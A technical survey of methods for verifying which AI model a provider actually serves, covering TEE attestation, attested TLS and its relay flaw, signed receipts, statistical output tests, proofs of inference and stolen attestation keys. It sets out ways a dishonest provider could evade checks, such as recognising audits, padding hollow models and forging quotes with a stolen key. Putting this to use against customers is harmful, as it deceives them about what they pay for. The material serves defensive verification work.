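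Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026) describes a working example. The service runs AI models in confidential VMs for tasks such as summarising a user's messages. Before releasing new software, Meta sends the software's hash to a log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and gets back a signature showing that Cloudflare has recorded it. The user's phone checks these signatures, which expire after a few weeks for the VM's base image and a few months for models. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn entries every three hours.

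The log doesn't stop Meta from releasing harmful software, but it leaves a record that outsiders can find. Someone then has to examine the software, which Meta says it will make available to eligible researchers. Some logs use a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that ends in a single value, so readers can check that the keeper shows everyone the same entries. Meta says Cloudflare's log is simpler and doesn't use a Merkle tree, so users rely more on Cloudflare's honesty.

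### Hashing the weights

Since the launch measurement doesn't cover weights that the server program reads from a disk, the program has to hash them itself. It can then either abort startup if the hash is wrong or record the hash in a runtime register.

Hashing hundreds of gigabytes of weights for every request would be impractical. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once, when it starts, and includes the hash in every later attestation. The hash covers both the base model and an adapter, a smaller set of weights that modifies the base model's behaviour. If it covered only the base model, a provider could change the model's answers by changing the adapter, without changing the hash.

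The program also has to hash the same copy of the weights that it uses. The operator controls the disk, so a program that hashes a file and later reads it again might get different data the second time. The program should instead copy the weights into protected memory, hash that copy, and send the same copy to the GPU.

Anyone can calculate the reference value for an open-weight model by downloading and hashing the files. But if the provider quantizes the weights, the hash changes. The provider then needs to publish the quantized files or a conversion procedure that lets outsiders reproduce them exactly.

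### Fixing the serving settings

The right weights can still produce different answers under different settings. For example, a server could hash the 16-bit weights and then compress them to 4 bits. It could also add a hidden system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the user's message) or send some requests to a smaller model at busy times. Ruling this out requires either source code that fixes these settings or a TEE that measures them.

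The security firm Trail of Bits found a gap of this kind when it audited Meta's WhatsApp service before launch. The VM loaded configuration files after its software was measured, so a malicious employee could have used them to make the server run extra code without changing the attestation. Meta now checks these settings strictly. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends that developers either measure everything a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

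Routing is harder to check because a large service uses many machines. In Meta's system, the user's phone connects to a VM called the orchestrator, which sends work to other VMs that run the models. The phone checks the orchestrator's evidence, and the orchestrator checks the other VMs' evidence. The user can rely on the orchestrator's checks only because its measured code requires them.

### Committing to closed weights

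A company can publish the hash of a model without publishing the weights, since nobody can work out the weights from the hash. This commits the company to one exact set of weights, because different weights would produce a different hash. Meta does this with the models and system prompts in its WhatsApp service. If a system prompt is short, someone could guess the text and check the guess against the hash. Adding a secret random value to the prompt before hashing prevents this.

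The customer can learn that the model is the same one that ran yesterday or that an auditor tested. Suppose a safety institute runs 5,000 test questions on a closed model and publishes the results with the hash of the model's weights. If a customer's evidence contains the same hash, the results apply to the weights now in use. If the company later changes even one weight, the hash will differ, but the customer won't know whether the change was trivial or important.

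The hash also doesn't reveal the model's size or quality. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long whether the model has 8 billion parameters or 400 billion. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows how a provider could exploit a similar gap in zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it ran a computation on secret weights without revealing them. The provider can pad a small model with zeros and other filler until it has the size of the advertised one. The proofs remain valid, but the provider only has to run the small model's computation. A customer who has only the hash of a closed model likewise has to rely on the company's claims about the model's size and quality, unless an auditor has tested it.

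### Why identifying code does not vouch for it

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program behaves well. A correctly measured server program might:

- forward each request to another company's model and return the reply
- download and run new code after it starts
- contain a bug that lets an attacker take it over

A careful reader of the source code should notice the first two, but bugs are easier to miss. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

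### Binding the evidence to the connection

A customer who has checked the software, weights and settings still needs to know that the attested machine is the one answering. Most services protect their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the customer's computer (the client) and the server use a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on shared secrets. The server also sends a certificate containing its public key, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. Both sides then encrypt their messages with keys derived from the shared secrets.

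Attested TLS adds evidence from a TEE to this process. How much the evidence proves depends largely on what the server puts in the report data:

| Report data | What a match shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific to the client or connection | A TEE produced this evidence at some point | The evidence could be old |
| The client's nonce | The evidence is new | The connection could lead to a different machine |
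| The nonce and the server's public key | A TEE has just attested this key | Someone outside the TEE could have the private key |
| The public key and a value derived from the connection's secrets | The TEE has access to this connection's secrets | The attested software could leak those secrets |

Trail of Bits found that Meta's evidence originally contained nothing to show it was new. An attacker who broke into one TEE could have kept using that TEE's evidence indefinitely. Meta first added the client's TLS nonce to the evidence. According to Meta's October 2026 white paper, the report data now also cover the server's public key.

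Cocos AI, a system for computing on several parties' private data, used a similar method. Its developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain that the client sends a random 64-byte nonce at the start of the handshake. The server, which runs in a confidential VM, generates a new key pair for each connection and puts this value in the report data:

SHA3-512(public key || nonce)

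The server includes the attestation report in its certificate. The client calculates the same hash and compares it with the report data, then checks the report's signature and measurements.

### The 2026 analysis of attested TLS

*TEE Anchor* (2026) classifies designs as weak if they bind only a nonce, and as robust if they bind connection-specific data such as the server's certificate. A formal analysis published the same year found a weakness in both kinds.

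In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied seven ways of binding evidence to a TLS connection during the handshake. The methods used nonces, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, or a combination of these. Using ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, they found that none of the methods prevented relay attacks, in which the client accepts genuine evidence from one machine while connected to another.

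The researchers required the client and the attested server to share the same secret. If the client accepts evidence e on a connection with secret x, and the server produced e on a connection with secret y, then x must equal y. They tested this at three levels:

1. the shared secret from the Diffie-Hellman exchange
2. the key that protects the client's handshake messages
3. the key that protects the client's data after the handshake

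A method that reaches one level also reaches the levels below it. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, none of the existing methods reached even level 1. Sardar and colleagues conclude that evidence sent during the handshake can reach level 2 at most. The level 3 key depends on handshake messages that come after the evidence, so the server can't include the key in the evidence.

If the report data include the server's public key, the attack also requires a leaked private key. This is hard to get because a TEE is supposed to keep that key secret. But software bugs, hardware attacks or poor random numbers can expose keys, and some operators supply the key from outside the TEE, which a dishonest provider could do deliberately. Anyone reviewing the source therefore needs to check that the server generates its private key inside the TEE and never exports it.

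The vulnerability received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026. OpenCVE's *CVE 2026 33697* (2026) lists Cocos versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, and recorded no known exploitation at the time. The researchers found the same weakness in these systems:

| System | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Edgeless published a warning in July, but the researchers still considered Contrast vulnerable |
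| Meta's Private Processing | The researchers still considered it vulnerable after Meta changed its binding |
| A demonstration from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | The consortium archived the code in July |
| Two TLS libraries from Privasys | Privasys moved both to attestation after the handshake |

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) described this position in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. Meta's white paper from the following month still describes sending the evidence in a certificate during the handshake.

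The same draft compares the score of 7.5 with lower scores for several recent attacks on TEE hardware, and calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are weak evidence for that claim, because two of the hardware attacks have no score and someone might use a hardware attack to get the private key in the first place.

### Attestation after the handshake

The Cocos developers accepted the finding. They point out that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, but agree that it shouldn't depend on this alone. They plan to bind the evidence more closely to the handshake, which should bring the protocol to level 2, and to explore attestation after the handshake.

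Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw is in the protocol, not in the hardware or attestation itself. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, and recommends the company's approach of attesting a TEE first and then giving it a secret for setting up the connection. This could work, but delivering the secret also requires secure binding, so that the sender can be sure it reaches only the attested TEE.

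A proposed standard by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, lets the client request evidence once the handshake is over. By then both sides can use a standard TLS function, called an exporter, to derive a value from the connection's secrets. The server's evidence has to include:

binding value = Hash(public key || exported value)

The exported value is 32 bytes long and also depends on a request value that can contain the verifier's nonce. The client calculates the binding value itself and rejects the evidence if the value in the evidence differs. Evidence from another connection fails this check because that connection has different secrets and so a different exported value.

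The proposal still relies on the software in the TEE. The server must generate its private key there and never release it, and the TEE must measure the code that handles TLS. If that code leaks the connection's secrets, the binding value will still match.

An application might also send private data before attestation has finished. Paul Wouters raised this risk at an IETF meeting, according to the minutes in the IETF's *SEAT*. Under the proposal, both sides wait for attestation to finish and cannot use a TLS shortcut that lets a client resume an earlier connection.

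TLSLatch enforces the delay with separate software on the client's machine, which holds back outgoing data until the attestation checks succeed. Gu, Chen and colleagues designed it to work with existing applications and TLS libraries (*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, 2026). TLSLatch checks that the server's part of the current Diffie-Hellman exchange came from inside the TEE, so stealing the server's long-term private key isn't enough to impersonate the server.

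Engineers haven't agreed on when attestation should happen. At an IETF meeting in March 2026, Yaron Sheffer asked the working group to adopt a proposal for attestation during the handshake, according to the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*. A later version of the proposal adds further attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues reply that the post-handshake step could be enough on its own, and would be simpler. Sardar says in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that their own proposal was still undergoing formal analysis in April.

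### Attested routers

Many customers reach models through an API router, a service that forwards their requests to several providers. The customer's TLS connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider. The router's operator can therefore read and change both requests and answers. This is especially dangerous for coding agents, because the operator could alter a command that the agent then runs on the customer's computer.

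*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) presents AEGIS, a router that handles messages inside an enclave. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay outside. Software on the customer's machine checks the enclave's measurement and TLS key before sending the request. The measured program contains a fixed list of provider addresses, so the operator can't redirect the request to a server of its own.

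The researchers tried four types of attack, including altering commands and stealing passwords. All four worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The enclave added about 6 milliseconds to each request.

The code that handles messages is 851 lines long, which makes it practical to review. To test this, the researchers planted ten security flaws and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. Real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones, but a customer could repeat such a review before trusting the router.

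AEGIS could rule out the kind of substitution that customers of unofficial resellers may face, because the request has to reach an approved provider unchanged. It can't detect when a provider swaps its own models. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest and don't require it to attest anything.

### AEX: linking a request to its answer

A secure connection lets the customer check where an answer came from, but not prove it to anyone else. Both sides of a TLS connection have the keys that protect its messages, so the customer could have made up the answer. A signed receipt solves this problem.

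*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a receipt format for existing model APIs. The service adds a signed object to its normal response. This object contains a hash of the request and a hash of the answer. The service puts the data in a standard form before hashing it, so differences in spacing or field order don't change the hash. The customer can choose whether the request hash covers the whole request, all but certain fields, or only certain fields. In the last case, the hash also records which of the selected fields were absent, so that nobody can add them unnoticed.

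Most chat services send answers in small chunks as the model produces them. AEX links these chunks in a hash chain, shown here without the fixed labels it adds before some of the hashes:

- C₀ = SHA-256(original request hash || final request hash)
- Hᵢ = SHA-256(i || chunk i)
- Cᵢ = SHA-256(Cᵢ₋₁ || Hᵢ)

The final request hash differs from the original only if the service declares a change to the request, such as filling in default settings. For an answer with 200 chunks, the service signs C₂₀₀. If someone removes chunk 80, swaps two chunks or attaches the answer to a different request, C₂₀₀ changes.

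AEX doesn't prove which weights the service used or that the service added no hidden prompt, as Guan acknowledges. If the provider signs the receipt with an ordinary key, the customer still has to trust the provider. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects to signed receipts because the signer is the party suspected of cheating.

A receipt signed with a key generated inside a TEE links an answer to the measured program if the quote covers the public key and the program signs only answers it has produced itself. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a similar signed statement that covers the model, the inputs, the system prompt and the output.

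### Checking one chat answer

Suppose a provider offers Llama 3.1 405B with 8-bit weights, no system prompt and no routing to other models. It runs the model in a TDX virtual machine with eight Blackwell GPUs. A customer connects, requests evidence after the handshake and asks, "Is 2,027 a prime number?" The model answers, "Yes." The customer's software receives these items, with hashes shortened to four characters:

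| Item received | Comparison | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|
| TDX quote and certificates | Intel's root key, revocation lists and required security versions; debug flag off | A genuine, up-to-date TDX machine produced the quote |
| MRTD 5e07, runtime registers and event log | Values that independent groups got by rebuilding the published software; replay of the log | The VM loaded the published firmware, operating system and server program |
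| Proof of an entry in the public log | The log keeper's public key and the measurements in the quote | The provider has publicly recorded this software |
| Eight GPU reports | NVIDIA's certificates and reference manifests; the nonce from the measured program | The GPUs are genuine and have the expected firmware and settings |
| Weights hash a94c, recorded in a runtime register | The hash of the published 8-bit weights | The server program loaded the advertised version of the model |
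| Settings hash 03d8, also in a runtime register | The hash of the published settings | The server is using the declared prompt, precision and routing rules |
| Report data c61e | A hash of the server's TLS key, its receipt-signing key and the exported value, calculated by the customer's software | The connection leads to the attested VM, and the signing key belongs to it |
| Signed receipt | Hashes of the question and answer; the signing key covered by the report data | The attested program returned "Yes" to this question |

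If everything matches, the customer can conclude that the declared server program ran Llama 3.1 405B with the declared settings and returned this answer. This assumes that the hardware protection worked and that reviewers understood the source code correctly. The reviewers need to have confirmed, for example, that the program gets its answers from the loaded model, accepts reports only from the GPUs it uses, and keeps its private keys inside the TEE.

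If the weights were closed, the customer would compare a94c with a hash from an earlier session or an auditor's report. A match would show that it was the same model, but not that it was Llama 3.1 405B. Without the receipt, the customer could still check the answer's origin over the live connection but couldn't prove it to anyone else later. None of these checks show that 2,027 is prime, which the customer would have to work out separately.

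## Why attestation gives a yes-or-no verdict and output testing a probability

Every comparison in the chat example either matched or failed. If the provider offers no attestation, the customer has only the answer "Yes", which a much smaller model would probably also have given. To test such a provider, the customer has to collect many answers and calculate how likely they would be if the provider were honest.

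### The hypothesis behind an output test

Cai and colleagues set up the problem as a statistical test. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model responds to prompt x with text y, and let P_actual(y|x) be the same probability for the provider's service. The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest:

H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x that customers might send

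The tester sees only samples of text, so it may accuse an honest provider (a false alarm) or clear a dishonest one (a miss). Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate, often at 5%, and then measure the test's power, the chance that it catches a real substitution. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a power of 0.05 is no better than accusing providers at random.

Cai and colleagues consider four ways in which a dishonest provider might escape:

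- **Quantization.** The provider serves a compressed copy of the right model, whose answers differ only slightly from the original's.
- **Random substitution.** The provider sends a share s of requests to a cheaper model. The tester then samples from a mixture, (1 − s) · P_spec + s · P_alt, which gets closer to the honest distribution as s shrinks.
- **Benchmark evasion.** The provider recognises likely test questions, for example by comparing them with published ones, and sends only those to the genuine model.
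- **Withholding information.** The provider removes API features that the better tests need.

Providers can have innocent reasons for withholding information. Several large providers restricted one feature after researchers used it to reconstruct the full list of scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens.

### What Cai and colleagues found

Cai and colleagues began their April 2025 experiments with text classifiers, which are models trained to identify a text's source. Earlier researchers had used them to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one family with about 80%. Cai's team trained classifiers to separate four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 responses from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as random guessing.

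Asking the model to identify itself works no better. The models usually gave the right family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or quantization. A provider can also hide the family with a system prompt. When Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models were given a system prompt saying they were Llama, their answers to identity questions became much less accurate.

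They also examined the two-sample test of Gao and colleagues, which found differences at 11 of 31 commercial endpoints. The test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within the provider's responses) + (average similarity within the reference responses) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

Similarity here is the number of positions at which two responses have the same token. If responses within each group agree at 9 positions on average, but responses from different groups agree at only 7, MMD² is 9 + 9 − 14 = 4. MMD² should be close to 0 if the distributions are identical. To judge whether 4 is large, the tester shuffles the responses between the groups many times and recalculates MMD² each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 4 or more, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

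Cai and colleagues applied the test to responses of up to 50 tokens on 25 Wikipedia prompts. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, even when every response came from the quantized copy. Power was higher for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models when most responses came from the 8-bit copy, but it fell to about 0.05 when that share was 20%.

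Some of the 20 endpoints that passed Gao and colleagues' test may not have been serving the original weights. The failures are also hard to interpret, because Cai and colleagues measured quite large discrepancies between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider.

Benchmark scores are even less sensitive to partial substitution. Suppose the advertised model gets 80% of questions right, the substitute gets 70%, and the provider sends a tenth of requests to the substitute. The expected score is 79%. On a 1,000-question benchmark, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the tester would be unlikely to notice the one-point drop. The provider may also have seen the benchmark.

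Even with greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), where the model always picks the likeliest next token, the same model can produce different text from the same prompt, so a difference doesn't prove cheating. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order of operations affects the rounding. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that a model's results therefore vary with the GPU routine and with how many requests the server processes together. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change too.

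Log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token, carry much more information than the text. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from an ordinary API. But four of the eleven providers they surveyed in March 2025 returned none, and two others returned a value for only one token. The values also come from the provider, which could store genuine ones and return them for questions it recognises.

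### Later tests and the problem of honest variation

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a test that is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary user prompts and sends each only once. For every prompt, the tester generates 100 responses from a trusted copy of the model. The tester scores each response, including the provider's, by how far down the trusted model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to fall, then finds where the provider's response ranks among the 100. Over many prompts, an honest provider's ranks, scaled to between 0 and 1, should be spread evenly.

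The researchers averaged each test's power over substitution rates from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit copies, the rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64 and the MMD test 0.21 to 0.63. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test scored 0.049, no better than accusing at random. Both tests easily detected hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safety behaviour.

The same study shows that a trivial difference can cause an endpoint to be flagged. The MMD test flagged one company's Mistral endpoint every time because the endpoint left out a space at the start of each response. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time.

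*API-TAIL* takes on the larger problem that honest providers use different settings. Its developers score each response by how surprising it is to the advertised model:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A response's surprise is the sum of the negative log probabilities of its tokens. A higher temperature makes all of a provider's responses more surprising, whereas diverting some requests adds a few responses that stand out. The tester therefore first finds the temperature that brings the average z closest to zero, then counts the responses with z above 3. To set the limit for this count, the tester runs the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and takes the highest count that honest service would rarely exceed. In one set-up, the test flagged an endpoint if more than 7 of 200 responses had z above 3.

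The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test set-up. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. When the researchers calibrated the MMD and rank tests to allow for the same honest variation, both had zero power against 10% substitution.

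API-TAIL is the most convincing of these output tests, but it still misses some cases. When the substitute was the previous release of the advertised Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, the test's chance of detecting it from long responses never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted to the substitute. On short responses, endpoints that openly served 4-bit weights passed almost every time.

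The verdict also depends on which settings the tester counts as legitimate. The test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in at most 3.5% of audits when the list of legitimate settings included repetition and presence penalties, but in 27% when the researchers removed them.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests resellers by comparing their responses to fixed probes with records from 16 known models. The method can estimate which model is answering and what share of requests a reseller has diverted. These estimates may help a tester decide what to investigate, but they are based only on a sample.

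### The arithmetic of repeated audits

Suppose a provider substitutes a share s of requests, and a test of one substituted response exposes it with probability d. One randomly chosen request then exposes the provider with probability s × d. If the audits are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − sd)ⁿ

With s = 0.05, d = 0.1 and n = 100, the chance of catching the provider is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

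| Share substituted (s) | Chance of exposing one substituted response (d) | Chance of success in 100 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 5% | 10% | 39.4% | 598 |
| 25% | 10% | 92.0% | 119 |
| 5% | 100% | 99.4% | 59 |

The formula overstates how reliable the test is, because it assumes that an honest response never looks suspicious. If each honest response had a 1% chance of looking suspicious, 100 audits of an honest provider would produce at least one suspicious response 63% of the time. API-TAIL therefore sets a limit on the number of suspicious responses instead of rejecting a provider over a single one.

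Even a good test leaves doubt about the providers it flags. If 100 of 1,000 providers cheat, a test that catches every cheat and has a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 145, and 45 of those would be honest.

Sending more requests helps only if the provider treats them like any others. If the provider recognises every audit and answers it with the genuine model, s is zero for the audited requests, and P is zero however large n becomes. The provider might recognise an audit by its questions, the account that sends them or the sudden burst of traffic. The rank test's developers hadn't tried it against a provider that knows how the test works and reroutes prompts accordingly.

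### What is deterministic about attestation

Attestation checks whether a signature is valid and whether a hash equals the reference value, and each check either passes or fails. Attestation is deterministic in the sense that anyone who runs these checks on the same evidence with the same keys, reference values and policy gets the same verdict.

An 8-bit copy of a model has a different hash from the original, so it fails attestation even if no classifier could distinguish the two. If the customer's software requires valid evidence on every connection and a receipt for every answer, substitution is also caught when it affects only some requests. When a provider diverts one request in 20 to an unattested machine, each of those requests fails its own check. The provider gains nothing by recognising an audit, because the customer checks every request.

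The policy still involves judgement, for example about whether to accept machines with the status OutOfDate. A quote that passes today may also fail tomorrow if Intel revokes a key. A rejection doesn't prove that the provider was dishonest. The provider may have installed a harmless update before publishing its hash, or the machine may have a fault like the mismatched GPU record that Google Cloud describes.

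Attestation identifies the program that produced the text without predicting the text, so the model's output doesn't have to be deterministic. At a temperature of 1, an attested model might answer the same question differently each time, and every answer could have a valid receipt.

Trusting the hardware also involves probability, because a customer who sees "valid" still has to judge how likely it is that someone has stolen the attestation key.

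### How often a valid attestation could be wrong

A false acceptance happens when every check passes but the declared model didn't produce the answer. Suppose the hardware is sound, the measured code does what its reviewers believe, and nobody has broken the cryptography. Then the accepted evidence is true. A false acceptance therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

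P(false acceptance) ≤ P(compromised hardware) + P(measured code does not do what is claimed) + ε

The last term, ε, covers forged signatures and different files with the same hash, and is negligible. Because no shortcut is known, an attacker who computed 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) SHA-256 hashes would have roughly a 6 in 10³⁰ chance of finding two inputs with the same hash.

The other terms are much larger, and nobody can calculate them from first principles. If a customer put the chance of compromised hardware at 2% and the chance of misleading code at 1%, the bound would be about 3%, but another customer could reasonably choose different figures. Physical attacks have shown that the hardware term isn't zero when the operator has physical access to the machine. The code term includes mistakes in reviewing the source, exploitable bugs and weak binding between the evidence and the connection.

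Repeating attestation doesn't reduce these terms the way adding samples improves an output test. If the operator has a stolen key, a thousand valid quotes are no more reassuring than one, because the same flaw affects them all. Output tests don't rely on the hardware, so they can provide a separate check. If an attested endpoint repeatedly fails a well-calibrated test, the customer has good reason to suspect the machine, the code or the settings.

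Attestation also needs the provider's cooperation, whereas anyone with an account can test outputs. Guan calls fingerprinting and equality tests "inferential", which is fair, but if a provider doesn't offer attestation, an inference may be all a customer can get.

### Proving the computation with mathematics

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the bound no longer depends on the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, then sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it from the given prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which also keep the weights secret, as a defence against model substitution.

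A simple example shows how someone can check a large calculation without repeating it. Suppose a server claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The customer picks a random vector, such as r = (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Both are (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the server had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (63, 145) and the claim would fail. Multiplying a large matrix by a vector takes far less work than multiplying two large matrices. A wrong C could still pass for some values of r, but this is very unlikely when the numbers in r are drawn at random from a large range. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks and cover every step of the computation.

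The verdict is therefore also probabilistic in principle, though the chance of error is tiny. Solberg calculates that it is at most 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹, for the interactive form of Sable's proof, under a standard idealised assumption about hash functions. The customer still has to trust that the programs that create and check the proofs have no serious bugs.

These systems have to replace the model's rounded arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic, because a proof needs one correct result for each step. The provider then has to serve the integer version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version and the usual 16-bit model had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Two Qwen3 models lost less on ordinary tasks. Their integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit originals on a general knowledge benchmark and a set of school mathematics problems.

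Costs have fallen fast. *DiFR* (2025) concluded that proofs were impractical for production, citing one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. By November 2026, two systems had proved much larger models on a single GPU:

| | Sable | FlashProve, from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model reported | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
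| Speed | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 windows |
| Longest context reported | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proof size | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB per request |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | Every generated token, the random sampling and the point where the answer stops | By default, one token that follows the window |

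The speeds aren't directly comparable. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one CPU core, which is acceptable for an auditor but awkward for a chat service. About 20,000 Sable proofs would also leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits open-weight models for now.

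FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply under an optional policy, but with a looser criterion than its default. It doesn't check random sampling, and a provider could cut a reply short and still have a valid proof for the shorter version.

Older or less specialised systems remain slow even on small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 526 seconds to produce a proof for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters, on 16 tokens of context. The test used 32 CPU threads and no GPU.

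A proof binds the answer to the committed weights and the stated prompt, so a hidden system prompt would show up as a different prompt. The proof does not establish the quality of secret weights, as the hollow-model attack shows. A TEE can also protect the customer's prompt from the operator, while a provider that generates a proof normally has to read the prompt.

### Having a second party run the model

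A customer could instead ask someone else to run the same model on the same prompt and compare the results. This needs no special hardware and takes about as much computation as the original run. It works only if the second party is honest, has the weights and is allowed to see the prompt. For a closed model, the provider would have to share its weights with an auditor. Model size matters only because the second party needs enough machines to run the model, so anyone with a large enough GPU server can check Llama 3.1 405B this way.

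The difficulty is again that honest machines round differently. One remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable, so that any mismatch counts as an error. Another is to compare intermediate values and allow small differences. Ong and colleagues, in *TOPLOC*, take the second approach:

1. The provider runs the model and picks out features of its activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers.
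2. It encodes them in 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens and sends them with the answer.
3. The checker runs the advertised model on the prompt and the finished answer, and compares its own activations with the provider's.

The checker already has the whole answer, so it can process the tokens together instead of generating them one at a time, which makes checking much faster than the original inference. The tests produced no false alarms and no misses across several types of GPU. Passing the check is therefore strong evidence against the substitutions tested, but the error rate is still experimental, and a provider that deliberately designs a substitute to pass might have more success.

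*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work further. The provider commits to all the activations with a hash tree, then reveals only the values and weights along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verification 12.4 milliseconds. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The faster method checks only part of the computation, so one check can miss a change elsewhere.

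Checks that take a lot of computation become more practical if the customer applies them to only a few requests. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for detecting model substitution, excessive quantization and inflated token counts without a TEE. Under the audit formula, if a provider substitutes 5% of requests and the check always catches a substituted one, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

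The provider must not be able to tell in advance which requests the customer will check. For example, it could be required to send a signed commitment with every answer before the customer chooses which ones to check. Even a provider that could spot every ordinary audit would then learn of the check too late to switch to the genuine model.

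## What the guarantee assumes about the hardware and its owner

Attestation works only if nothing but the chip's own signing software can use the attestation key. On Intel machines the same applies to the PCK, the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, because anyone who has it can certify an attestation key of their own. To estimate the chance that hardware is compromised, a customer mostly has to ask who could have taken or misused these keys.

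### What a stolen key allows

If an attacker reads one customer's prompt out of a TEE, the harm is limited to that customer. But an attacker who copies a PCK can write quotes on any computer, with any measurements, for programs that never ran in a TEE. These quotes can deceive anyone who relies on attestation, including people who have never used the machine the key came from. The attacker can keep signing after losing access to that machine, until the chip maker finds out and revokes the key.

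The provider in the earlier chat example advertises Llama 3.1 405B. With a stolen PCK, it could run the 70-billion-parameter model on an ordinary server and sign a quote containing the expected MRTD and runtime registers, including the record of the weights hash a94c. It could put its own TLS and receipt-signing keys in the report data. It would still need genuine GPU reports, but it could get them from other machines, because the software that should check where they came from wouldn't be running. The customer would get a valid receipt for an answer from the wrong model, and the provider could also read the customer's prompts.

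### Flaws that a chip maker can patch

In 2018, researchers disclosed Foreshadow, a flaw in Intel processors that let software outside an enclave read the data inside. They used it to extract SGX attestation keys. SGX still used anonymous EPID signatures then, so anyone with one leaked key could impersonate any machine in its group.

Intel repairs this kind of damage through a process called TCB recovery. With PCK certificates, it works like this:

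1. Intel releases an update to the processor's microcode (its built-in, updatable instructions) that closes the flaw and raises the machine's security version.
2. The updated processor derives a new PCK, which depends on that version. Someone who copied the old PCK can't work out the new one.
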